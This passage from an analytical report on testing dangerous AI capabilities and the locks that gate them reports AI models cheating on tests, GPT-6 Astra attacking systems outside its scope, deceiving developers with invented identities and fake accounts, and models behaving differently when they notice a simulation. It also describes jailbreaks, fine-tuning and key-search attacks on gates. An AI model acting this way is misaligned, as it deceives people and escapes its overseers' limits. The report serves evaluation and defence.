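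| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A failed test can easily mislead. In April, Mythos Preview did not solve Cooling Tower, a range about attacks on industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the attempt revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. A month later, a newer version of the same model solved the whole range.

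The Last Ones is also an easy target. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and began building harder ranges. Zero Energy took five months to build and has stronger security, with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

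Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons to read this result cautiously. The network had automated protection but no security staff, one of Windows's stronger defences was off, and the cloud services that most organisations use were missing. A setup error, also described in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. All of this except the missing cloud services clearly made the task easier. But AISI thinks that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

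Models also sometimes reach the goal by a route the testers have forbidden. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested did this at least occasionally. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Such successes overstate the skill under test, so testers have to check how the model reached the goal before counting a success.

A capable model may do harm that no user asked for, and cheating is one example. In September 2026, AISI tested for such harm by running GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs.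 GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission. When AISI rewrote the instructions to specify which systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked systems outside that scope.

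In OpenAI's own tests, the models had ranked the other way round. When OpenAI gave them very hard tasks and a tempting forbidden shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The two sets of tests put the models in different situations, and AISI's main reservation about its own tests is that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's figures, published later that month, support this. Vetting key holders carefully may not prevent harm if the keyed configuration attacks somebody else while working as an agent for an honest user.

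### From a result to a decision

Developers use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. Each threshold describes an ability, and a model that has it needs stronger safeguards before release and often during development.

A model meets OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

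On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to meet the threshold. Besides the benchmarks, it relied on tests in which experts set the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary account full control. The ExploitBench results came from Astra with the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders, not from the default version. For a hosted model, this is equivalent to testing with the key applied.

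The threshold leaves a lot to judgement. It does not define "many" systems, and Irregular's mixed results could support either verdict on that condition. AISI's later Zero Energy test fits the other condition better because the models received only a goal and no further guidance, although they started from too favourable a position. OpenAI had a conflict of interest in judging its own model, but a verdict of Critical meant more work and delay for the company. Outsiders have more reason to check cases where a developer finds that its model is below a threshold.

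Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons differ in the kind of weapon and in who receives the help. CB-1 applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. CB-2 applies to help with novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the company's policy changes, so CB-2 verdicts from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

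The undergraduates in the trial by Hong and colleagues are similar to the people CB-1 is about. Their results are barely relevant to CB-2, which would have to be tested with trained scientists and different tasks. A gate may need separate tiers for CB-1 and CB-2, because the same key could add very different amounts to what a virology student and an experienced virologist can do, even if both are authorised users.

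A threshold also needs a rule for inconclusive results like the trial's. Such a result would leave the capability open if the developer adds a gate only after someone has demonstrated uplift, but closed if the developer removes a gate only after someone has ruled out serious uplift. The second, stricter rule suits an open-weight release, while a hosted developer can open a tier on weaker evidence and close it again if the next test goes badly.

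### How far a result reaches

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes the abilities a model demonstrates in tests as a lower bound on what it can do, because a failed test proves very little. It also cautions that it is unclear how well an ability shown in one context carries over to another. Even within the biology trial, the models seemed to help people grow cells but made frequent mistakes with DNA sequences. The gap can be much larger between fields. Astra's cyber results are almost no guide to whether it could help a novice in a laboratory, so a developer with gates around both virology and cyberattacks has to run two evaluations.

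Results also go out of date. Anthropic now says that models such as Claude Opus 4, which was in the 2025 trial, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. Its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work, and it has tightened its rules in response, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend.

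Better tools and longer runs can get more capability out of a keyed configuration years after its release, even though the published weights do not change. Testers of an open-weight model therefore have to leave a margin for methods that do not exist yet.

A gate can become pointless if a rival model has the same capability without one. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best cyber models from four months earlier on AISI's shorter tasks. Developers should therefore repeat the evaluation from time to time, comparing their model with the best freely available one.

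### Containing the test itself

In these evaluations, testers switch off a capable model's safeguards and ask it to attack targets, and in 2026 several of the evaluations harmed outsiders. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during the company's cyber evaluations. According to Help Net Security, the cause was a misconfiguration that left a third-party testing environment connected to the open internet.

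AISI had its own incident the same month, but it had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, to give them the conditions a skilled human attacker would have. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several they were not, but did not say how they were allowed to use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI's *Blog* adds that Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack.

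AISI ran the later Zero Energy tests without internet access. This is much safer, but the model can't use tools and information that a real attacker could download, so the score is more likely to understate the danger. Developers should accept this limitation when they first test an unfamiliar model. They can allow a few specific downloads once they have seen how it behaves.

The test environment for a gated model may also contain the key. An agent that escapes from a TLM evaluation, or an intruder who breaks into one, could take the key file. Replacing that key would require pretraining the model again. If the developer discovers the theft before publishing the weights, it can at least cancel the release.

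## How much of the capability remains without the key?

Testers measure residual capability by the public configuration's score in the restricted field, but that score is hard to interpret because part of it would remain however well the gate worked. A model that has never seen a virology paper can answer some virology questions from general biology. Testers therefore also need to score a model of the same size, trained the same way but on data without the restricted material. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtered models of this kind.

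Suppose, with invented figures, that the keyed configuration answers 70% of a set of virology questions, the public configuration 45% and the filtered model 40%. The gate fails to withhold five percentage points, which the developer might fix by changing the gate. No gate could withhold the other 40, because the filtered model reaches that score without the restricted data. To lower it, the developer would have to remove some ordinary biology from the training data as well. The whole 45% counts in the release decision, because an attacker can use a correct answer wherever it came from.

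Training a filtered model is expensive because it has to be done from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this at a useful size in *Deep Ignorance*, a joint work by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. A developer of a much larger model could train only small filtered versions and extrapolate to the full size, which is cheaper but less certain.

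### Why the TLM tasks do not measure a hazard

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* calls its three tasks proxies and acknowledges that models of the size it uses cannot be tested directly on sensitive capabilities. The tasks are suitable for testing the mechanism because a filtered model would score at or near zero on the invented biographies and on Spanish, so almost any knowledge of either in the public configuration would have to be a leak.

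Virology has no such clean baseline, because the public configuration is supposed to learn ordinary biology and medicine. That knowledge already raises its virology score, so a leak that added a few points could easily go unnoticed. Instruction following raises another difficulty, because it is more a way of responding than a body of knowledge. A plain text predictor can often answer a question if the prompt begins with a few answered ones, so some of the locked ability was probably there before the key existed.

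The biography scoring also favours the gate, because the researchers always took the model's most likely next token and counted only exact matches. If training had moved the correct salary from the model's thousandth choice to its second, the score would still be zero. Testers could look for such traces by comparing the probability that the public configuration assigns to the true facts with the probability assigned by a model never trained on them. The paper uses such a model only in its test of fine-tuning attacks.

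### How to read a compute ratio

GRAM's compute ratio is easy to misread. To calculate it, Roland and colleagues measured the all-data baseline's loss in each field about 100 times during training and fitted a curve to the results:

$$L(s) = A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{test}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{base}})}$$

$L(s)$ is the baseline's loss after $s$ training steps, and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants chosen to fit the curve. The inverse function $L^{-1}$ gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss. $\ell_{\text{test}}$ is the final loss of the model under test, and $\ell_{\text{base}}$ is that of the baseline.

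Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss produces a large difference in the ratio. If we assume, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $s_0$ is zero, a ratio of 0.5 means a loss only 7% higher than the baseline's, and a ratio of 0.1 means a loss 26% higher. A ratio of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the model has lost half its knowledge of virology.

The children's stories show the effect of removing a topic. In one prompt, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The baseline continued with a spaceship and a green alien. GRAM with the alien module off wrote about tiny robots in the fields, and the filtered model also wrote about a robot. Both robot stories were still fluent and lacked only the aliens.

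Roland and colleagues caution that the fall in the ratio as the models grew is only relative, because each model is compared with a baseline of its own size. A large model with a ratio of 0.4 can have more knowledge of virology than a small one with a ratio of 0.7. They tentatively suggest that the ratio falls because small models improve in every field mainly by learning ordinary language, which the general data also contains, while larger baselines go on to learn things found only in the virology papers. So a falling ratio is a good sign for the gate but doesn't show that a larger release is safer. The developer has to judge that from the public configuration's absolute performance on tasks.

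### What an exam score can and cannot show

Researchers often use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. Several findings suggest that 25%, the expected score from guessing, is the wrong baseline for a model with no hazardous knowledge left.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of the 128 cyber questions they checked to be harmless. A model that answered those 20 at its usual rate of 58% and guessed at the rest would score about 30%, and one that answered all 20 correctly would score 37%. *SHRED* (2026) looked for long words from each correct answer in the texts that unlearning methods are supposed to make a model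 forget, and found none for more than half of the cyber questions. This check is crude, but it supports the paper's conclusion that many questions depend on knowledge from outside those texts. Comparing against a filtered model avoids having to guess the right floor, because the filtered model's score already includes the effects of harmless questions and test-taking tricks.

O'Brien and colleagues also removed from the test every biology question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a harder version with 1,076 questions, they gave the model each answer separately, calculated its probability adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. The filtered models scored at chance level on this version. A failed experiment shows why such precautions are necessary. When the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately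 false biology texts, the models' scores often went up. The false texts were unlikely to have taught the models correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

A score can also be suspiciously low. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful text, produced lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did, even though it starts from a model that has already learned the material. *Leak@k* (2025) gave models a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% after unlearning with RMU and 94.2% after unlearning with NPO. The paper counts the NPO result as effective removal, but a learned habit of avoiding the subject could produce the same figures. If a public configuration scores clearly below the filtered model,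 testers should suspect that some of the capability is suppressed rather than absent.

Even a score near 25% leaves room for doubt when the test is short. As an invented example, take a public configuration that gets 135 of 500 four-option questions right, or 27%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate behind a percentage, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

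Here $\hat p$ is the observed share of 0.27, $n$ is 500 and $z$ is 1.96. The interval runs from about 23.3% to 31.1%, so the model's true accuracy could be six points above chance. A model that can answer 8% of the questions and picks at random on the rest would score about 31%, so this one might be able to answer about 40 of the 500 without guessing. To narrow the margin to two points on either side of chance, a tester would need about 1,800 questions, but WMDP has only 408 on chemistry.

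A model that scores at chance even on a long test may still help with a real task, partly because the user can supply what the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. They point out that the extra help may be small, since a person who can find the paper can read it without the model. But explaining a paper and applying it to the user's own problem is a large part of what people use models for. Testers should therefore go beyond exam questions and also test the public configuration with documents and search tools, at least for an open-weight release, where nobody can stop users from adding them.

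### Knowledge that does not appear in the answers

Vanagas and colleagues define two standards for a closed gate. A configuration meets behavioural separation if its answers in the restricted field are no better than chance, within a stated tolerance. It meets representational separation if a probe also does no better than chance, within the same tolerance. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the correct answer from the configuration's internal signals.

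The masking gap is the best probe's accuracy minus the model's own accuracy. If a model answers 27% of questions correctly and the best probe gets 60% from the model's internal signals, the gap is 33 points, and the model has kept most of the knowledge but doesn't use it. A filter on the output produces the largest possible gap because it leaves those signals unchanged. A gate that removes the capability lowers the probe's accuracy as well as the model's.

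The size of the masking gap depends on which probes the testers try. A simple probe may miss knowledge that a better one would find, so a small gap is convincing only if the probe is good. With a TLM, even a good probe reads only the signals that the public configuration produces, and in that configuration the tier parameters are in the wrong places. The masking gap could therefore be zero even though the published file contains everything the key unlocks. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* lists analysis of internal signals among its untested attacks, so even the masking gap is unknown for a TLM.

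### What remained after rank gating

Vanagas and colleagues ran the most careful published test of a gate's residual capability. They tested two models of 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B, on all three WMDP question sets, which have 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Before measuring anything, they divided each set in two. They used only the first part to search for restrictive profiles, and read the results on the second part once, after choosing the profiles.

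The table gives the suppression, the number of percentage points by which each profile lowered the score in its own field. A negative number means the score went up.

| Model | Field | Questions used in the search | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Biology | 10.1 | 6.1 |
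| SmolLM2-1.7B | Chemistry | 7.4 | −4.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Cybersecurity | 7.9 | 2.5 |

On Qwen3, suppression fell by about half in biology and by two thirds in chemistry, and the cyber profile slightly raised the score instead of lowering it. On SmolLM2, the chemistry profile raised the score. This happened because a search that tries hundreds of profiles on the same questions will favour some that did well on them by chance, and that advantage disappears on new questions. The same applies to a TLM developer who tries several values of β, or a GRAM developer who adjusts how often the core is frozen, and keeps whichever gives the lowest public score. Each of them needs a set of questions that played no part in the choice. The set can be used only once, because a developer who adjusts the gate after seeing the results has started selecting on it.

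Vanagas and colleagues also applied this rule to their own ideas. They had predicted that if a profile only masked a capability, some of the capability would return when that profile was combined with others, so combining profiles could expose masking. The correlation was 0.88 on the search questions but −0.39 on the held-out questions, and they reported the idea as a failure.

The held-out figures also show how little the gates removed. With no restriction, Qwen3 scored 40.1 points above chance on the held-out biology questions. The biology profile removed only 3.8 of those points, so a user barred from biology would still have got about 61% of the questions right. The paper concludes that its gates remove capability rather than mask it, and the probe results on Qwen3 fit that. The masking gap was 13% of the gap for a pure filter in biology, 7% in chemistry and −5% in cybersecurity. But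 these results describe only the small part of the capability that was lost, and the model could still use the rest. The chemistry probe was also weak, scoring only 34.3% on the unrestricted model, which itself answered 47.8% correctly. The researchers did not run probes on SmolLM2.

The gate may have had less effect on cybersecurity partly because Qwen3 had little cyber capability to remove. The unrestricted model correctly answered 43% of the cyber questions in the search set, against 68% in biology. When Vanagas and colleagues compared only questions that the unrestricted model had answered correctly, restrictions affected cyber and biology about equally. The gate might therefore work better or worse on a model with substantial offensive cyber skill.

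### Combined restrictions and pooled answers

Vanagas and colleagues use two terms from mathematics for the combinations of profiles that a service with several tiers has to test. The meet of two profiles is what one user gets when both profiles' restrictions apply. The join covers everything either profile allows, and it represents two users who share their answers.

The researchers measured how much a meet, which applies several profiles together, reduces useful skills. On SmolLM2, no single profile changed the score in distant subjects such as philosophy and international law by more than 1.6 points, but applying all three together lowered the held-out score in those subjects by 17.1 points. On Qwen3, the same combination lowered it by about four points. When the profiles came from separate searches, every combination on either model exceeded the researchers' 10% limit on fluency loss.

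The restrictions themselves held up better. On the held-out questions for Qwen3, adding a second restriction never restored more than 2.4 points of what the first had suppressed, and it usually suppressed more. This isn't guaranteed, because the proof that restrictions accumulate assumes that lowering a level never improves a score, but 383 of the 2,016 single changes that the researchers measured improved one.

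Users who share answers get whatever any one of them can obtain. Even two users who are both barred from virology can gain if their profiles differ, because one profile may leave intact an answer that the other spoils. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require the join of the profiles to be safe for any group of users that might cooperate. On Qwen3, three of the joins were identical to the unrestricted model, because the profiles restricted different matrices and at least one user had full access to each matrix. The requirement is cautious, since those users still couldn't run the full model themselves, but testing each profile separately would have missed the problem.

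The number of configurations doubles with each added module. GRAM's four modules give 16, and ten would give 1,024. Each of GRAM's four fields is locked in eight of the 16 configurations, so testing residual capability takes 32 measurements, not counting tests of users who pool their answers. Roland and colleagues' main results cover six configurations: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. A developer can reduce the work by offering only a few combinations and testing those. The TLM's tiers need less testing because each tier includes the ones below it. Three keys therefore give only four configurations, and users who pool their answers have roughly the access of whoever holds the highest tier.

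## Does the gate hold against an attacker who knows how it works?

Measuring residual capability shows what the public configuration can do while the gate stays closed. Adaptive red-teaming tests whether attackers can open the gate.

Testers should get the full design, because attackers will probably get it too. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, so only the key should need to be secret. The same rule suits a gate in published weights. The TLM method is public, so an attacker can train a small TLM with a known key and practise attacks on it. The original 180M model took about 12 hours to pretrain on eight GPUs.

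### What the attacker starts with

He and colleagues distinguish several kinds of attacker who can only send prompts to a hosted model. Some use simple tricks, such as claiming that the world is about to end. Others practise on a different model with the same kind of lock and then try their best prompts on the target. The strongest practise on an exact copy of the target and use its responses to improve each prompt. He and colleagues treat this adaptive attack as the upper limit of what prompting can achieve.

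An open-weight release gives attackers much more to work with.

| Starting position | What the attacker can do | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Look for prompts that open the gate | Hosted release |
| A lower-tier credential or key | Use what that tier opens and compare it with the public configuration | Either release |
| The weights | Inspect, retrain and rearrange the model in private | Open-weight release, or theft |
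| The weights and some of the private data | Retrain the model on that data and check its answers against known facts | Open-weight release, or theft |
| The weights and part of the key | Look for the rest of the key | Open-weight TLM |

An attacker can hold several of these positions at once. In the three-tier TLM, a customer with the lowest key also has the weights. That customer knows which units the lowest key moves, can rule those units out for the higher keys, and has an example of how keyed units differ from the rest. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* does not test this attacker, although any developer who grants a lower tier creates one. Someone with the complete key doesn't need to attack the gate, so that case is a key management problem.

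### Gates that depend on the prompt

He et al. report that at most 5% of their attacks on Locket succeeded, even when the attacker had a copy of the locked model. That rate would cost a company little if the locked feature were a paid mathematics tutor, but it would be far too high for a dangerous capability. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 14 tries.

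SudoLM did much worse in an independent test. In *Position*, Li and Kim (2026) rebuilt it on Llama-2-7B with medical knowledge as the locked field. Direct questions without the key got past the lock 0.27% of the time, but a known jailbreak that supplies the opening words of the model's answer raised the rate to 45.73%. When the lock covered facts about a small group of invented authors, direct questions alone got past it 66.94% of the time.

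Passwords are weaker still against an attacker who can fine-tune the model. On tasks that need a long answer, such as writing code, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden ability with a single good demonstration. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked abilities on other kinds, even those locked with a different password. This makes sense if the lock is a single learned habit of answering badly, so that training it away on one kind of problem removes it on the others.

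Poor demonstrations worked less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, it became better than Llama 7B but stayed below its own full ability, however many answers they used. They could often recover most of the remaining ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, as long as the first demonstrations were not too bad. An attacker who cannot write good answers may therefore still be able to unlock most of the model's ability if they can recognise good ones.

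### Three attacks on a TLM

The TLM researchers tested three attacks, all on the 180M model that had learned the 400 invented biographies in its keyed configuration.

They began with fine-tuning, which had opened the password locks. The attacker has the weights and 200 of the biographies, and trains the whole public configuration on them. The researchers did the same to an ordinary model and to a TLM that had not yet learned any biographies. All three models memorised the 200 biographies within a few epochs, or passes through the data. After 100 epochs, none of them could recall the facts about the other 200 people, so the locked knowledge had given the TLM no advantage. (The reported zero is probably rounded. The ages run from 22 to 85, so a model that had learned the format and guessed would get about one age in 64 right.)

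The test is well designed because the two comparison models help distinguish learning from the attacker's data, which would have improved all three models on the other 200 people, from a leak, which would have improved only the locked TLM. The result rules out a simple switch like the one in password-locked models, at least for this kind of knowledge.

The researchers ran all their attacks on biographies and chose each person's facts separately, so learning one person's salary reveals nothing about another's. Greenblatt and colleagues' demonstrations worked because they exercised a skill that many problems share. The closest test for a TLM would be to train the public configuration on a little Spanish and see whether a model with Spanish behind the key learns it faster than one without, but the researchers did not run it. Virology is more like Spanish than a list of salaries because its facts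 are connected, so a model can use some of them to work out others.

The next attacker has no private data but has obtained part of the key. The key to the 180M model lists 880 swaps. The researchers applied random subsets of 5% to 100% of these swaps, in steps of five percentage points, with 100 random draws at each level. Average recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were applied, then rose steeply, so a random 85% of the key would be almost useless to an attacker.

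At 90%, 88 swaps are still missing. Above that, the experiment tested only 95% and 100%, so it does not show how much an attacker could recover with, say, ten swaps missing.

In the last attack, the attacker looks for signs of the key in the weights. Private training changes only the tier parameters, which might make them stand out. The researchers ranked the neurons and attention heads in each layer by the size of their weights and picked the smallest. They picked exactly as many units as the key moves, so the F1 score of about 0.54 is both the share of picks that were right and the share of keyed units found. Random picks would be right roughly 5% of the time.

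*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* describes this test as intentionally favourable to the attacker, who knows the size of the key and how its units are grouped. Under Kerckhoffs's rule, testers should always assume the attacker knows both, since they are part of the design. The score of 0.54 also came from a very simple detector, and a better one might find more.

The developer may be able to remove this trace. Training in the two-tier experiments included a small penalty on the size of the keyed weights, which may partly explain why they were small. The three-tier experiment had no such penalty, and the score for finding keyed neurons fell from 0.54 to 0.33. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and the score for finding keyed attention heads rose from 0.30 to 0.50. The researchers suggest adding a training term that keeps keyed and other weights similar in size.

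### Could a guided search find the key?

An attacker who knew every neuron that the key moves would still have to find out which ones swap places. The number of ways to pair up $2k$ neurons is

$$\frac{(2k)!}{2^k\,k!}$$

The key to the 180M model has 878 neuron swaps, so $k$ is 878 and the number of possible pairings has more than 2,400 digits, which is too many for anyone to try them all.

The security of a TLM depends on whether an attacker can tell that a partly correct key is better than a wrong one. Similarly, people can solve a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle despite its enormous number of arrangements because they can tell when two pieces fit before the rest are in place.

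The partial-key test offers only limited reassurance on this point. Recall did not improve until the key was nearly complete, but it measures only exact matches, so it could stay near zero while the probability of the right answer rose steadily.

Random draws are also weak evidence about a guided search, which keeps changes that seem to help and drops the others. Such a search could reach arrangements that random selection would almost never produce. The test is good evidence about an attacker who has stolen a random part of the key, but not about one who is trying to work out the key.

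Because the developer knows the key, it can test whether an attacker would be able to see partial progress toward it. It can apply correct and incorrect swaps and compare their effects on the model's loss as well as its recall. If correct swaps look no better than incorrect ones until the key is nearly complete, that would be much stronger evidence that the gate holds than the published result. If the loss improves steadily with each correct swap, an attacker may be able to recover the key one swap at a time.

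*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* lists several attacks it did not try, including a structured search for the permutation, analysis of the model's internal signals, and attacks that combine study of the weights with knowledge of the task. It acknowledges that a stronger attack could use the differences in weight size to narrow the search. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in a different setting. The attack broke a protection that hides a model's internal signals by shuffling them, and recovered the weights for about $1 in queries.

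### Retraining a model after its module is gone

Someone attacking a GRAM model whose virology module has been removed has no key to look for and can only retrain the model. Roland and colleagues tested this attack by fine-tuning their models on small samples of the removed material. The table gives the compute ratios for the children's stories, where the attacker had 128 short passages from each removed topic. A ratio of 1 matches the baseline trained on everything.

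| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, modules removed | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Low-rank adapters, removed | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text in the restricted field. Training on a small sample brought it almost back to the baseline, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. The filtered model had no hidden knowledge of the topics to recover, so its gain of 0.09 measures how much a model can learn from the sample alone. GRAM also gained 0.09, which suggests that its core had little hidden knowledge either. The adapter method had the lowest ratios, but its general performance was weaker in this experiment.

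Roland and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 800M models, where the attacker had about half a million tokens from each restricted field.

GRAM resists the attack better when the core learns from restricted data less often. In a separate test on the stories, Roland and colleagues varied this from never to always. After the attack, the ratio was 0.78 when the core never learned from the restricted stories and 0.97 when it always did, which is about as bad as MaxEnt. The extra resistance again comes with a weaker keyed configuration.

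Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited, and they expect that more data or computing would partly restore the capability even in filtered models. Larger models recovered less in their tests, but the attacker always had half a million tokens, while the restricted training data grew with the model. That sample is about 22% of the virology data for the 50-million-parameter model but only 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. Part of the improvement at larger scale therefore comes from giving the attacker relatively less data, and a real attacker could collect far more virology text.

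Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. They conclude that defences against tampering can only make tampering more burdensome. This suggests that a realistic goal for a gate in published weights is to make breaking it at least as hard as teaching the public configuration the same subject from other sources. A stronger gate adds little, because attackers would choose the easier route.

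MaxEnt clearly fails this standard. GRAM roughly meets it against the small attacks that Roland and colleagues tried. Whether a TLM meets it depends on how hard the key is to find, which nobody has estimated.

### Should developers presume that a gate is insecure?

Li and Kim argue that any protection based on a secret trigger should count as insecure until it passes rigorous, standardised tests. They examined SudoLM and two other methods that depend on triggers in the prompt. One makes a model give a secret response that identifies its owner. In the other, SafeTrigger, a provider adds a hidden phrase that makes customers' fine-tuned models refuse harmful requests.

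Both had weaknesses. The ownership response appeared in 0.7% of the model's outputs from an empty prompt, compared with the 0.05% its designers had reported. Customers could weaken SafeTrigger by training in their own trigger with the opposite effect, which raised the success rate of harmful requests from 5.5% to 18.76%.

Li and Kim would test whether a protection works when it should, leaves the model's other abilities intact, survives later training, takes few resources to add, resists manipulation, and creates no new risks in use. They argue that a good benchmark result is not enough, because a protection can pass a narrow test and still fail after further training or under attack.

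The best argument for a TLM is that its gate relies on a rearrangement of the weights rather than a trigger in the prompt, so the jailbreak that beat SudoLM has no obvious equivalent against it. The TLM also survived a form of the fine-tuning attack that opens password locks. Li and Kim tested no gate of this type, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often a TLM would fail.

Independent tests are still needed despite this reply. Li and Kim's strongest evidence for their presumption is that designers overlooked or understated problems in their own methods. The evidence for the TLM is three attacks that its designers chose and ran. The designers have acknowledged the gaps, but no outside team has yet tried to fill them.

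One could also object that it is unclear what would overturn the presumption. Li and Kim set no pass marks for their six properties, and no number of failed attacks proves that a gate is secure. A developer can address this by setting the pass mark before testing, based on the harm a failure would cause. The presumption is right for a dangerous capability in an open-weight release, because the developer cannot undo a mistake. It seems too strict for a paid feature on a hosted service, where the provider can repair the gate after someone breaks it.

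### How to specify a test

Before testing, the developer should write down the test conditions and what will count as a failure of the gate. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away a partly successful attack or present a weak attack as a strong one.

Testers should have as much access as a realistic attacker could get. For a TLM, this means the weights, the training code, some private data, and practice models with known keys. If the release has several tiers, some testers should also have a lower-tier key. Testers of a hosted gate may need only an account, but a copy of the model makes the test stronger, as in He and colleagues' adaptive attack.

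The budget should cover staff, computing and data. The developer should publish it with the result. For an open-weight gate, a sensible minimum is the estimated cost of teaching the public configuration the restricted subject. If an attack fails on a smaller budget, breaking the gate could still be cheaper than teaching the subject.

Time is harder to match, because a test may last a few weeks while attackers can work on published weights for years. The developer can partly compensate by giving testers a head start, such as a list of the units that the key moves or a large part of the key. If testers still fail, that is stronger evidence that the gate holds. The developer can learn from a successful attack how much the gate depends on keeping that information secret.

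The testers should be independent of the people who designed the gate, and their pay should not depend on the result. When Li and Kim rebuilt SudoLM, it performed clearly worse than its designers had reported, even before any attack. The developer should check that the testers are competent by also giving them a gate known to be weak, such as a password lock. If a team can't open the weak gate, its failure to open the real one is little evidence that the real one is secure.

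Testers need a success criterion that distinguishes breaking the gate from teaching the model something new. In the invented example from the measurement of residual capability, the public configuration answered 45% of virology questions and a filtered model 40%. If testers fine-tune both on the same papers and the scores rise to 62% and 52%, the filtered model has gained 12 points from the papers. The gap has grown from five points to ten, which suggests that the attack also released some of the locked capability. The developer might decide beforehand that a gap of more than five points counts as a failure, and should set a separate limit for the public configuration's total score.

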